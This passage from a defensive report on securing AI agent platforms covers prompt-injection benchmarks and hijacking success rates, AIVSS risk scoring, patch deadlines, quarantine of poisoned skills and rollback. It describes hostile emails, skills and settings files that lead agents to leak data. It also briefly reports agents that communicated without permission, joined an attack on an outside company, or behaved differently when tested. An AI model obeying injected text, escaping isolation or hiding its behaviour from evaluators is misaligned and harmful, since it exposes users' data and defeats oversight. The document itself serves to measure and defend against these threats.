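| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a success in 50 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A threshold for a serious outcome should therefore start from the number of attempts an attacker could make. For email, 50 is a modest guess. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 10%, the operator would need about 1,400 test runs with no successful attack, and would have to repeat them after any change to the agent that might affect the result. For the password-reset theft, the operator can guard against the attack with much less work by confining the `message` tool to the current conversation and checking that the restriction works. Repeated attack tests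 are more useful for harm that no setting can block, such as the agent leaving an important email out of a summary.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Sixty runs of one hostile email roughly meet that assumption, but they measure only that email's success rate, and an attacker whose email fails will write a different one.

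The best-known demonstration is now old. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it in January 2025, using an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated email, travel, chat and banking tools. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded on the held-back tasks 81% of the time.

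The 11% figure was accurate for old attacks, but it was a poor guide to how the agent would handle a determined attacker. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments, which they were not designed for, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's setup.

CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each independent attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time and others hardly ever, a difference the average doesn't show. An operator should therefore apply the formulas to each scenario separately.

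The five tasks also differed in their consequences. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. The program ran in a large share of attempts, which is a much more urgent finding than the email result. A task that combined data theft with a ransom demand succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that a low success rate doesn't justify ignoring it.

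Operators can reuse strong attacks instead of writing all their own. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses the Gray Swan contest described earlier. Attacks that worked against the more resistant models often worked against the weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A test suite built from attacks on a weak model could therefore make a stronger one look safer than it is.

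### Function calling compared with MCP

How an agent connects to its tools may also affect which attacks succeed. With function calling, the developer sends the model a list of tools with each request, and the agent's own program runs whichever tool the model picks. With MCP, separate servers run the tools. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs in 3,250 attack scenarios with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Both designs had equivalent financial and healthcare tools and kept their default settings. Another model rated the outcomes, and its ratings agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300.

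| Attacks | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.5% | 62.6% |
| Aimed at the surrounding software | 88.0% | 57% |
| Aimed at the model | 59% | 68.3% |

Gasmi and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Under function calling, the tool list, the model's instructions and the code that runs the tools are closely connected, so an attacker who alters one can quickly affect the others. MCP separates them, but it passes more text between components, and any of that text may contain instructions for the model.

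These rates are weak evidence of how often an attacker who can only send an email would succeed. Some of the attacks altered intercepted traffic between the agent and the model service, or added a tool to the agent's list, and anyone who can do either has already broken into part of the system. The models tested are also well out of date.

Some of the study's results are hard to reconcile. For simple attacks, one part gives success rates of 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, while another gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. Five-step chained attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. Gasmi and colleagues define a chain as successful only if every step succeeds, so a chain can't be more likely to succeed than its first step. But in one function-calling setup, the measured rate rose from 35% with one step to 95% with five. Either the longer chains began with easier steps,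 or the judge counted partial successes.

The study supports repeating attack tests after moving tools from one design to the other. MCP's total was lower, but the total depends on the mix of attacks, so it isn't a good reason to choose MCP.

### HarnessRisk

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that tests complete agent platforms, including OpenClaw. In each of its 128 cases, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and an untrusted file, message or web page contains an attack. The cases cover configuration, the installation of skills and plugins, everyday work, stored memory, high-impact actions such as payments, and recovery after an incident. Each case has three user messages, and the email, payment and deployment systems are simulated. Bai and colleagues ran every case three times on each combination of model and harness, in a fresh environment each time.

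The table shows the attack success rates. Bai and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 only on OpenClaw.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable on OpenClaw as on Nanobot, so an operator can't rely on a model's published attack success rate if the test used a different harness. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and handling of memory, and the benchmark doesn't show which of these matters most. The OpenClaw runs used version 2026.3.24 with the lowest thinking setting, so a current installation that lets the model reason for longer may be more or less vulnerable. OpenAI and Anthropic have released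 newer models since these tests.

The rates are far above the 0.5% to 8.5% of the Gray Swan contest, apparently mostly because the tests are so different. The contest counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, whereas Bai and colleagues wrote each attack to fit naturally into the task. In some cases, a later user message described the hostile file as approved, and agents that had treated it as suspicious then stored its contents.

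Attacks on configuration had the highest average success rate on all three harnesses. In one case, the user asks the agent to set up a document index and summarise three topics. The accompanying settings file specifies a password in plain text and sharing with the whole workspace. An agent that copies those values completes the task but weakens the system's security. A configuration check could catch the change, so there is good reason to run one after any task in which an agent edits settings.

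Agents didn't always stop the attacks they noticed. On OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 pointed out a specific risk in 97.9% of runs, yet 31.2% of attacks succeeded. When asked to clean up after an incident, some agents correctly identified a malicious skill or a stolen token but left it in place. A tester who searches the replies for warnings would therefore overestimate the agent's safety.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it often fails to complete its tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 75.0% of the legitimate tasks on OpenClaw, while the other five models completed more than 92%. Some attacks on it may have failed because it never reached the relevant step. Testers should therefore record how often the agent completes the task with and without the attack.

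Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge the results. In a sample of 360 runs, it agreed with fixed checks 89.7% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 13% success rate from a 55% one, but not to measure a rate near 1%, where the judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the real successes. Dummy secrets and mailbox checks are better for measuring rates that low.

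Some attacks also take longer than a short test. An agent might save a hostile instruction to memory on Monday and act on it on Friday, so a test that ends on Monday would record the attack as failed. *HarnessSafe* (2026) addresses this with 328 cases on seven harnesses. It grades each attack by how far it gets, for example whether hostile text enters storage, crosses into a trusted area or leads to an unauthorised action. The grades help an operator decide what to fix. If hostile text often reaches memory but never triggers an action, the operator would start with the rule for what the agent may remember.

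### From test results to a risk assessment

A success rate doesn't show how much an attack matters. A risk assessment adds the asset at stake, the threat to it, the likelihood and impact of an attack, the existing controls, the risk that remains, and the person who owns that risk. For example, a company might find both a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.8 in the software of an isolated test agent and an unpinned skill on a customer service agent that reads customer records and sends email.

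| | Flaw on the test agent | Unpinned skill on the customer service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | A disposable container with dummy data | Customer records and the company's email account |
| Threat | An attacker runs commands in the container | The skill's author, or someone who takes over the author's account, publishes hostile instructions |
| Likelihood | Low, because outsiders can't reach it | Uncertain, but the agent would load the update without review |
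| Impact | Someone rebuilds the container | Customer data reaches an outsider |
| Existing controls | No network, no real credentials, a reset after each test | Logs, but no approval before sending |
| Remaining risk | Low | High |
| Owner | Head of testing | Head of customer service |

The likelihood of an attack through the skill depends on the chance that a hostile update appears and the chance that the agent obeys it. An attack test can measure how often the agent obeys. The operator makes a private copy of the skill, adds an instruction to email a dummy customer's record to a test address, and runs the agent with it repeatedly. If the agent sends the record in 45 of 60 runs, the operator can estimate that about three quarters of such attacks would work. The test doesn't measure how likely the skill's author is to turn hostile or lose control of the account, so someone has to estimate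 that separately.

The owner should be someone with the authority to accept the risk or pay to reduce it. OWASP suggests that security assessors score the risks while system owners and business managers decide how much risk is acceptable. A security analyst can report that the agent sends email without approval, but the head of customer service knows what adding an approval step would cost.

### The limits of CVSS and the AIVSS formula

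Ranking by CVSS score would put the test agent first, because the skill has no CVE and therefore no published score. CVSS's optional environmental metrics would lower the test agent's score because the agent is isolated, but the skill would still have no score. CVSS also has no field for the result of repeated attacks, such as 45 successes in 60 attempts.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, tries to account for what an agent can do with a flaw. It starts from a CVSS base score $C$ and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

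$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(C + (10-C)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

$F$ is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, its reliance on natural language, its use of context, its unpredictability, how hard its decisions are to trace, its memory, its ability to change identity, its work with other agents, and its ability to modify itself. $T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, partly because reusing a prompt injection takes no special skills. $M$ is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

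In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but with $F = 6.5$, $T = 0.97$ and $M = 1$, the AIVSS score is 7.1, which is high. When the agent's abilities contribute more to the score than the flaw does, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on a patch. This is good advice for prompt injection, which usually has no patch.

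The system is still a draft in several respects. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security vendor Spektion (2026) still described it as current in the middle of the year. OWASP calls the minimum of 0.67 for $M$ provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their protections work. The formula requires a CVSS version 4.0 score, and OWASP warns against using version 3.1 scores.

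AIVSS also pushes most scores towards the top. Of OWASP's ten examples, three have a critical CVSS score, three high, three medium and one low. After the adjustment, seven are critical and three are high. A company that scored all its agents this way could have a long list of critical findings and not know which to fix first.

### Ranking the two findings

Suppose that the test agent's 8.8 is a version 4.0 score. The agent is autonomous only inside its sandbox, has limited tools and keeps no memory between tests, so a reasonable total for its factors is $F = 3$. If the company has tested the isolation, $M = 0.67$, and the AIVSS score is

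$$(8.8 + 1.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.97)\times 0.67 \approx 6.1.$$

The skill needs a CVSS score before it can have an AIVSS score. OWASP fills in the CVSS calculator for its own examples, and an assessor can do the same here. Suppose that the result is 5.0. The agent sends email without approval, acts on customers' messages, remembers earlier conversations and loads new instructions from the skill, so $F = 6$ seems fair. Nothing prevents a hostile update from sending data out, so $M = 1$, and the score is

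$$5.0 + 5.0 \times 0.6 \times 0.97 \approx 7.9.$$

The skill now ranks above the flaw. The order depends on what each agent can reach and on the protections around it, as the table shows. In the third row, the test agent's new access also raises its factors to $F = 6$.

| Situation | Flaw on the test agent | Unpinned skill |
|---|---|---|
| The company has tested the isolation | 6.1 (medium) | 7.9 (high) |
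| The isolation is only partial, or nobody has tested it | 7.6 (high) | 7.9 (high) |
| Someone gives the test agent real credentials and a network connection | 9.5 (critical) | 7.9 (high) |
| The isolation holds, and the customer service agent has partial protection | 6.1 (medium) | 6.6 (medium) |

OWASP treats scores within the same band as equal, so the second and fourth rows are ties. The third row matters most in practice. Developers often give a test system real credentials to track down a fault and forget to remove them. The flaw then needs immediate attention, even though neither its code nor its CVSS score has changed.

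One weakness of the formula is that it can't score the isolated agent below $8.8\times0.67\approx5.9$, even if every factor were zero and the container held nothing of value. A person comparing the two agents would probably see a much larger difference than their scores of 6.1 and 7.9 suggest.

### The objection that the scores are subjective

Many of the inputs are judgements, and small changes in them can change the rating. In OWASP's example of the assistant with the altered goal, the assessor gives the agent full marks for self-modification because the attack changes its goal. OWASP's scoring guide reserves full marks for an agent that can run code or change its tools or control flow, and gives half marks to one that can change only its own prompts or configuration. Half marks seem to fit the example better, and would reduce the final score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the rating from high to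 medium.

The skill's score is even less certain. OWASP's supply chain example has a CVSS score of 9.3, but in that example the library is already malicious. An assessor who scored the skill as if the hostile update had already happened might start from 9.3 and reach 9.7. Another might start from 5.0, set $T$ to 0.5 because nobody has reported an attack on this skill, and reach 6.5, which would put the skill in the same band as the flaw on the test agent.

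OWASP acknowledges that the scores only indicate an order, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in risk as the step from 9 to 10. It therefore tells assessors not to average them. But the formula itself adds and multiplies such numbers, so the decimal places make the scores look more precise than they are.

The objection is therefore right about the scores, but it doesn't follow that the order of the two findings is arbitrary. A rough cost comparison shows how wrong the estimates would have to be. Suppose that rebuilding the test container costs \$1,000 and a leak of customer records costs \$500,000. Even if someone were certain to attack the test agent this year, the expected loss would be \$1,000. If three quarters of hostile updates succeed, as in the test above, the skill has a larger expected loss whenever the yearly chance of a hostile update is above

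$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.75\times 500{,}000}\approx 0.27\%,$$

or about 1 in 375. The dollar figures are invented, but a manager can replace them and see whether the order changes. People who disagree about the ranking can then argue about one number, the chance of a hostile update, instead of ten factors.

The comparison also depends on facts that a tester can check by trying to reach the internet from the test container, looking for real credentials in it, and confirming that the customer service agent can send a dummy record to an outside address. If the container holds a working production password, the \$1,000 estimate is wrong, whatever score the assessor chose.

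A score is still useful for sorting hundreds of findings, as long as the inputs are recorded with it. Two people can score a sample separately, and where their bands differ, the recorded factors show what they disagree about. OWASP is also working on decision trees based on SSVC, an existing method that uses a few questions about a flaw to decide how to handle it. That may well be the better approach for these two findings. The company can pin the skill today, which takes a few minutes, and schedule the test agent's update for later, provided the agent stays isolated until then.

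## Scan schedules, patching and change control compared with ordinary software

A company that postpones updating an isolated test agent has to decide how long the update can wait and what would require installing it sooner. Ordinary IT has rules for both decisions. Payment-card rules set a maximum interval between scans, and new US federal rules set a deadline for each repair. Neither set of rules is specific to AI agents, but an operator can adapt much of them.

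### Intervals and deadlines in ordinary practice

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that requires vulnerability scans at least once every three months. The PCI Security Standards Council's *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"* sets 90 days as the longest acceptable gap and calls for a missed scan to be run within a day or two if possible. The standard also requires a scan after every significant change, so a company that replaces its web server in February can't wait for its scheduled April scan.

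A company also has to fix what the scans find. According to the Council's slides, *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, an approved outside company scans the internet-facing addresses, and the scan fails if any flaw has a CVSS score above 3.9. The company handles flaws in internal systems according to the risk it has assigned to them, then scans again to confirm the repairs. In another answer, *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, the Council expects a passing scan for each of the previous four quarters. These rules didn't change in 2026, but in June the Council asked for comments on the current version, 4.0.1, as a first step towards the next one.

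NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) presents patching as preventive maintenance. It describes the main difficulty as a trade-off between installing a patch quickly and testing it enough to be sure nothing important breaks. In August 2025, NIST revised SP 800-53 to cover in more detail how organisations test, deploy and verify updates (NIST, 2025).

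The federal deadlines changed much more. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases the urgency of a repair on four questions. Can outsiders reach the system? Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Does a successful attack give total control or only partial control? CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out the first. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) summarises the deadlines:

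| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for signs of a break-in | In the catalogue, and gives total control |
| 3 days | Some others, such as an automatable flaw that gives total control of an exposed system |
| 14 days | Most others in the catalogue, and several serious combinations outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

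The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to address any recent flaw in the catalogue. Agencies have to meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, though CISA was already setting very short ones before then. DiMolfetta (2026) reported one such order on a Tuesday, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. An agency can sometimes comply without installing a patch, by disabling the vulnerable software or taking it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*).

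The directive binds only civilian federal agencies, but FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory for providers from the same date. It also called its older process of monthly scans insufficient. After 7 March 2027 it will revoke the certification of any service that still doesn't follow the new rules. FedRAMP also tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't, which seems a sensible default for software as new as agent platforms.

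The exploited Langflow flaw described earlier would probably fall under the three-day deadline, because it let anyone run code on the server without logging in. The first of the four questions, whether the system is exposed, works less well for agents. CVE-2026-25253 let attackers take over OpenClaw gateways that had no public address, through the owner's browser. An agency that answered "not exposed" could give itself a longer deadline for a flaw that attackers could exploit with one link. For an agent platform, it is safer to answer "exposed" if the owner opens links on that machine or the agent reads text from strangers.

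### AI and the time left to patch

CISA shortened the deadlines partly because attackers' use of AI may leave less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code, but they still have to turn the flaw into a working attack. AI has clearly become better at this step. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

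Two CISA officials go further and say that AI is "vastly increasing the pace" of discovery, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But the figures they cite are about repairs. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. Such slow repairs would be a problem even if AI had found no flaws. The better argument for short deadlines is that defenders take weeks to fix a flaw while attackers need less and less time to exploit it.

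Restricting access to the strongest models probably won't give defenders much extra time. In October, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download are 6-7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), so a capability that only a few companies have in spring could be available to most attackers by the end of the year.

It is unclear whether agencies can meet a three-day deadline. CISA found that only 1% of the vulnerabilities at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, said he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a law firm's alert,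 adds that the deadline assumes a patch or another remedy already exists. Someone with one OpenClaw gateway has a much easier job than a federal agency, but only if they hear about the flaw in time.

The time between scans counts against the three-day deadline. If an operator scans every $T$ days, a newly listed flaw waits $T/2$ days on average before the scanner reports it. With weekly scans, the deadline passes before the scanner reports the flaw in $4/7$ of cases, or 57%. Quarterly scans are too infrequent for OpenClaw, because about 500 advisories would appear between scans at the rate its developers published them in the spring.

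### A schedule for an agent platform

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies ask for "regular" security assessments of agents, including penetration tests and red teaming aimed at agent behaviour, but set no interval. They also ask organisations to compare the agent registry with the running agents "periodically" and to verify approved tools "regularly". The Agent Baseline, by Familusi and colleagues, also sets no intervals. It requires new attack tests when an agent or its operating context "materially changes", and security tests for each releasable version of a component the organisation develops itself.

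None of these sources prescribes the schedule below. It takes the 90-day limit from the payment-card rules, the daily check from the federal deadlines and most of the triggers from the Agent Baseline. The other intervals are judgements, which an operator should adjust to what the agent can reach.

| Interval | Checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Compare installed versions with new advisories; compare settings with the approved state | Weekly checks would miss most three-day deadlines |
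| Weekly | Run the configuration audit; search for unregistered agents and MCP servers; scan public addresses | People can add agents and tools without installing anything |
| Monthly | Review exceptions and unused permissions | Temporary access tends to become permanent |
| Every 90 days at most | Run the full attack tests with some new attacks; try to break out of the sandbox; practise stopping and restoring an agent | Attackers improve even if the agent stays the same |
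| Yearly | Review the baseline and whether each agent is still needed | Tasks that happen once a year have shown which permissions they use |

The sandbox test should treat the agent itself as a possible attacker, because METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated without permission and joined an attack on an outside company. ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Test emails should therefore look like ordinary mail and arrive at ordinary times. If a tester labels the mailbox "security test", the results may show only how the agent behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

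Scheduled checks are meant to catch changes that nobody noticed. When an operator knows about a change, the relevant checks should run before it goes live.

| Trigger | Checks it calls for |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or reasoning setting | Full attack tests; a sample of ordinary tasks |
| Changed standing instructions | Review of the changed text; attack tests for the actions it affects; ordinary tasks |
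| New or updated tool, skill or MCP server | Component scan; new admission record; check for dangerous combinations; attacks that use the new component |
| New permission, credential or data source | Comparison of access with the capability profile; check for dangerous combinations; attempts at actions that should fail |
| New platform version | Configuration audit before and after; check of the running version; sandbox test; short attack test |
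| New advisory | Search for affected copies, including stopped ones; answers to CISA's four questions; check for signs of a break-in if attackers use the flaw |

With these triggers, the operator can also skip some checks. Replacing the mail agent's model changes no installed software, so the operator doesn't need to repeat the version scan. A library advisory doesn't concern how the agent responds to hostile email, so the operator can patch the library without repeating hundreds of attacks. Platform upgrades are harder to classify because they can resemble routine maintenance yet change the prompts and tools around the model. Bai and colleagues found that the same model could be four times as vulnerable on one harness as on another.

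The difficult part is noticing a change that should trigger tests. In ordinary software, a change usually arrives as a release, so a company can attach its checks to the release process. Familusi and colleagues point out that users can reprogram an agent in plain language while it runs, with no development or release step. The drift checks described earlier can still catch changes to stored files and start the right tests automatically.

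Repeating the attack tests after every chat message would make no sense. Operators can reasonably treat standing instructions as configuration and a request for one task as use. Memory falls in between, because a note saved today can affect the agent's work next month. At each quarterly test, operators could give the test agent a copy of the real agent's memory, with private data removed, so that the tests reflect what the real agent has accumulated.

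### Patches and other repairs

An operator can usually fix a flaw in the platform's code by installing a patched version. The operator then restarts the gateway and confirms that both the running copy and the copy on disk have the new version number. The flaw stays fixed unless someone restores the old software.

No software release fully fixes susceptibility to prompt injection. The operator can narrow the agent's permissions, which makes a harmful outcome impossible or less serious, or change the model, which can make it less likely. The Gray Swan contest showed that changing the model can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks and still leave some that work for a patient attacker. A new model may also be better at the task but worse at ignoring instructions from untrusted sources. For most findings, narrowing permissions is the better first repair, because the operator can test it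 with one attempt at the forbidden action and it still works after the next change of model.

The type of repair determines when someone can close a finding. For a code flaw, they can close it once no affected copy is running. For the password-reset theft, they can close it once a setting confines messages to the current conversation and a test confirms that no other tool bypasses it. If the only repair was a new model, the finding should stay open as an accepted risk, with an owner, the attack's measured success rate and a date for the next test.

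Ordinary software practice already allows fixes other than patches. A federal agency can disconnect a vulnerable server, and FedRAMP lets providers mitigate a flaw until attackers can no longer automate its exploitation or reach it from the internet. Administrators permanently isolate some machines that will never get a patch because their supplier has gone out of business. An agent that reads email is more like one of those machines than a server awaiting an update. The limits placed on it are the fix, so they should stay in place when the next version comes out.

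### Testing and reversing an update

A three-day deadline leaves no time to design a test, so an operator should already have a copy of the platform with dummy accounts, a few ordinary tasks and a short set of attacks. They update the copy to the exact version they intend to use, compare the audit results before and after, run the tasks and attacks, and then update one real agent before the rest. If attackers are already exploiting a serious flaw, it makes sense to disconnect the gateway first and test afterwards, because a day without the assistant does less harm than a stolen mailbox.

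When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, patching too quickly can destroy evidence. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases. Within two hours of a flaw's entry in the catalogue, an agency decides whether to look for a break-in. Over the rest of the first day, it saves data that would be lost when the machine is switched off, installs the patch and contains affected systems. It analyses the evidence on the second day and writes its report on the third.

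On an agent platform, the restart that completes an update also ends live sessions, and disposable sandboxes delete their contents when a job finishes. Familusi and colleagues therefore recommend saving a snapshot of agent workspaces before a routine reset erases them. The operator should also save the transcripts, memory and configuration, because they may contain the hostile text, which a conventional malware search would probably miss.

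An update can pass its tests and still cause trouble. ASD's ACSC recommends versioning and rollback to let an operator return an agent to "known-good" behaviour. For an ordinary program, that may mean reinstalling the previous package and restoring its settings. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, standing instructions, skills, tool definitions and memory, so the operator must save them together under one label. Restoring last week's OpenClaw version while keeping this week's model and prompt would produce a combination that nobody has tested.

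Some of these parts may be impossible to restore. The company that hosts the model can retire an old version, and a remote MCP server may offer only its current one. Keeping the agent's current memory may preserve a hostile instruction, but restoring an older copy loses legitimate notes. Rollback can't recall an email the agent has sent, and it brings back every code flaw that the update fixed. If attackers are using a flaw in the old version, it's usually safer to stay on the new version and switch off whatever broke.

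### Quarantine

When a component turns out to be malicious, an operator has to block it faster than the normal update process allows. Security teams traditionally isolate a machine or disable an account. Familusi and colleagues argue that with agents, they often need to quarantine a component instead, such as a poisoned skill, which many agents may share. Deleting one copy doesn't help much if another agent can load the same skill from a different folder.

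Suppose a skill used by twelve agents starts sending customer data to a stranger. The operator adds the skill's hash and source to a block list that every agent's loader checks, looks up the twelve agents in the component map, and stops any running or waiting jobs that have the skill loaded. They also revoke any credentials the skill could have read. A changed copy would have a different hash and could get past the block list, so the loader should also accept only approved hashes. Before an agent returns to work, someone has to check its memory for anything the skill left there.

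Stopping twelve agents over every odd event would soon do more harm than the attacks. Familusi and colleagues recommend a graded response. The system first refuses an action and gives the agent the reason and the approved way to request it. The second grade reduces the agent's permissions while a person decides what to do, and the third stops the agent. Explaining the refusal keeps uncompromised agents from retrying endlessly. But a hijacked agent receives the same explanation, so the approved route must always end with a check that the agent can't complete by itself.

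### Exceptions with an expiry date

Some findings can't be fixed right away, because a plugin that the business depends on may not work with the fixed version, or the supplier may not have released one. The federal directive also allows for such cases. According to the law firm's alert, agencies should contact CISA if a special case causes "severe difficulty implementing a specific patch".

The Agent Baseline requires each exception to have an owner and an expiry date. The record should also state what protects the system in the meantime and what happens when the exception expires. If someone only receives a reminder, the exception will probably be renewed without much thought. It is better for the agent to lose the risky permission automatically unless the owner renews the exception. No source sets a maximum length, but ending the exception by the next quarterly attack test would give the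 owner new evidence to consider.

An exception should end on its expiry date or when the conditions that justified it no longer hold, whichever comes first, and the daily settings check should include those conditions. For example, the company with the isolated test agent might reasonably allow 60 days for its update, but if someone gives the agent real credentials on day 10, the reason for waiting is gone. Federal deadlines can also change with circumstances. Taking a system off the internet can lengthen its deadline, and adding the flaw to CISA's catalogue can shorten it immediately.

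### Agents and ordinary software compared

| | Ordinary software | Agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an asset | Machines, programs, libraries, data and accounts | All of these, plus models, instructions, skills, tool definitions, memory and each agent's permissions |
| What can change without a release | Settings, data and services that someone else hosts | Also the agent's behaviour, through messages, fetched text, memory, remote tools or a new model |
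| Whether a test repeats exactly | Usually, with the same version, settings and input | Yes for settings and versions; no for behaviour, so testers need many runs |
| What public catalogues cover | Published flaws in code | Published flaws in the platform's code, but rarely malicious skills or a particular agent's response to hostile text |
| What a repair is | A fixed version, a changed setting or isolation | The same for code; for behaviour, narrower permissions, a different model or the removal of a component |

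The left column makes ordinary software look more predictable than it is. Web services also change without their users asking, and some bugs appear only once in a thousand runs, so the second and third rows show large differences of degree. The fourth row is closer to a difference in kind. A scanner can look up CVE-2026-25253 because everyone with an old version of OpenClaw has the same flaw. Whether one company's mail agent will obey a certain email depends on that company's combination of model, instructions and tools, so a scanner can't look it up.

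ASD's ACSC and its partners conclude that organisations should handle agent security within their existing security frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. Familusi and colleagues start from the differences, writing that existing controls still matter but "were not built for this mix of runtime programmability, access and autonomy".

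The two positions are much closer than they sound. The agencies acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, that the standards are immature, that rules designed for people don't always work for autonomous agents, and that current catalogues of threats may miss attacks unique to agents. Familusi and colleagues want companies to keep their identity systems, code review and security logs, and to extend their discovery tools instead of building a separate inventory. They say most existing supply-chain controls still apply to skills, because a team can review and version a Markdown file like any other source code, but they complain that copying the file into a folder can bypass the point at which those controls run.

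The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis. The agencies focus on who should manage the risk, while Familusi and colleagues focus on what existing tools fail to detect. The agencies have the better case on who should manage it, because a separate AI security team would need its own inventory, patch queue and exception list for gateways that the IT department already looks after. A flaw could easily go unpatched while each team assumed the other was handling it. But Familusi and colleagues are right that only adding agents to the existing scans would leave large gaps; for example, the mail agent could pass a quarterly payment-card scan and still forward a password reset to a stranger.

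The missing test fits within ordinary penetration testing. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's slides, a penetration test tries to exploit flaws, unlike a vulnerability scan, and complements scans without replacing them. A company that already pays for both could start by having its penetration testers send email to a mailbox that the agent reads.
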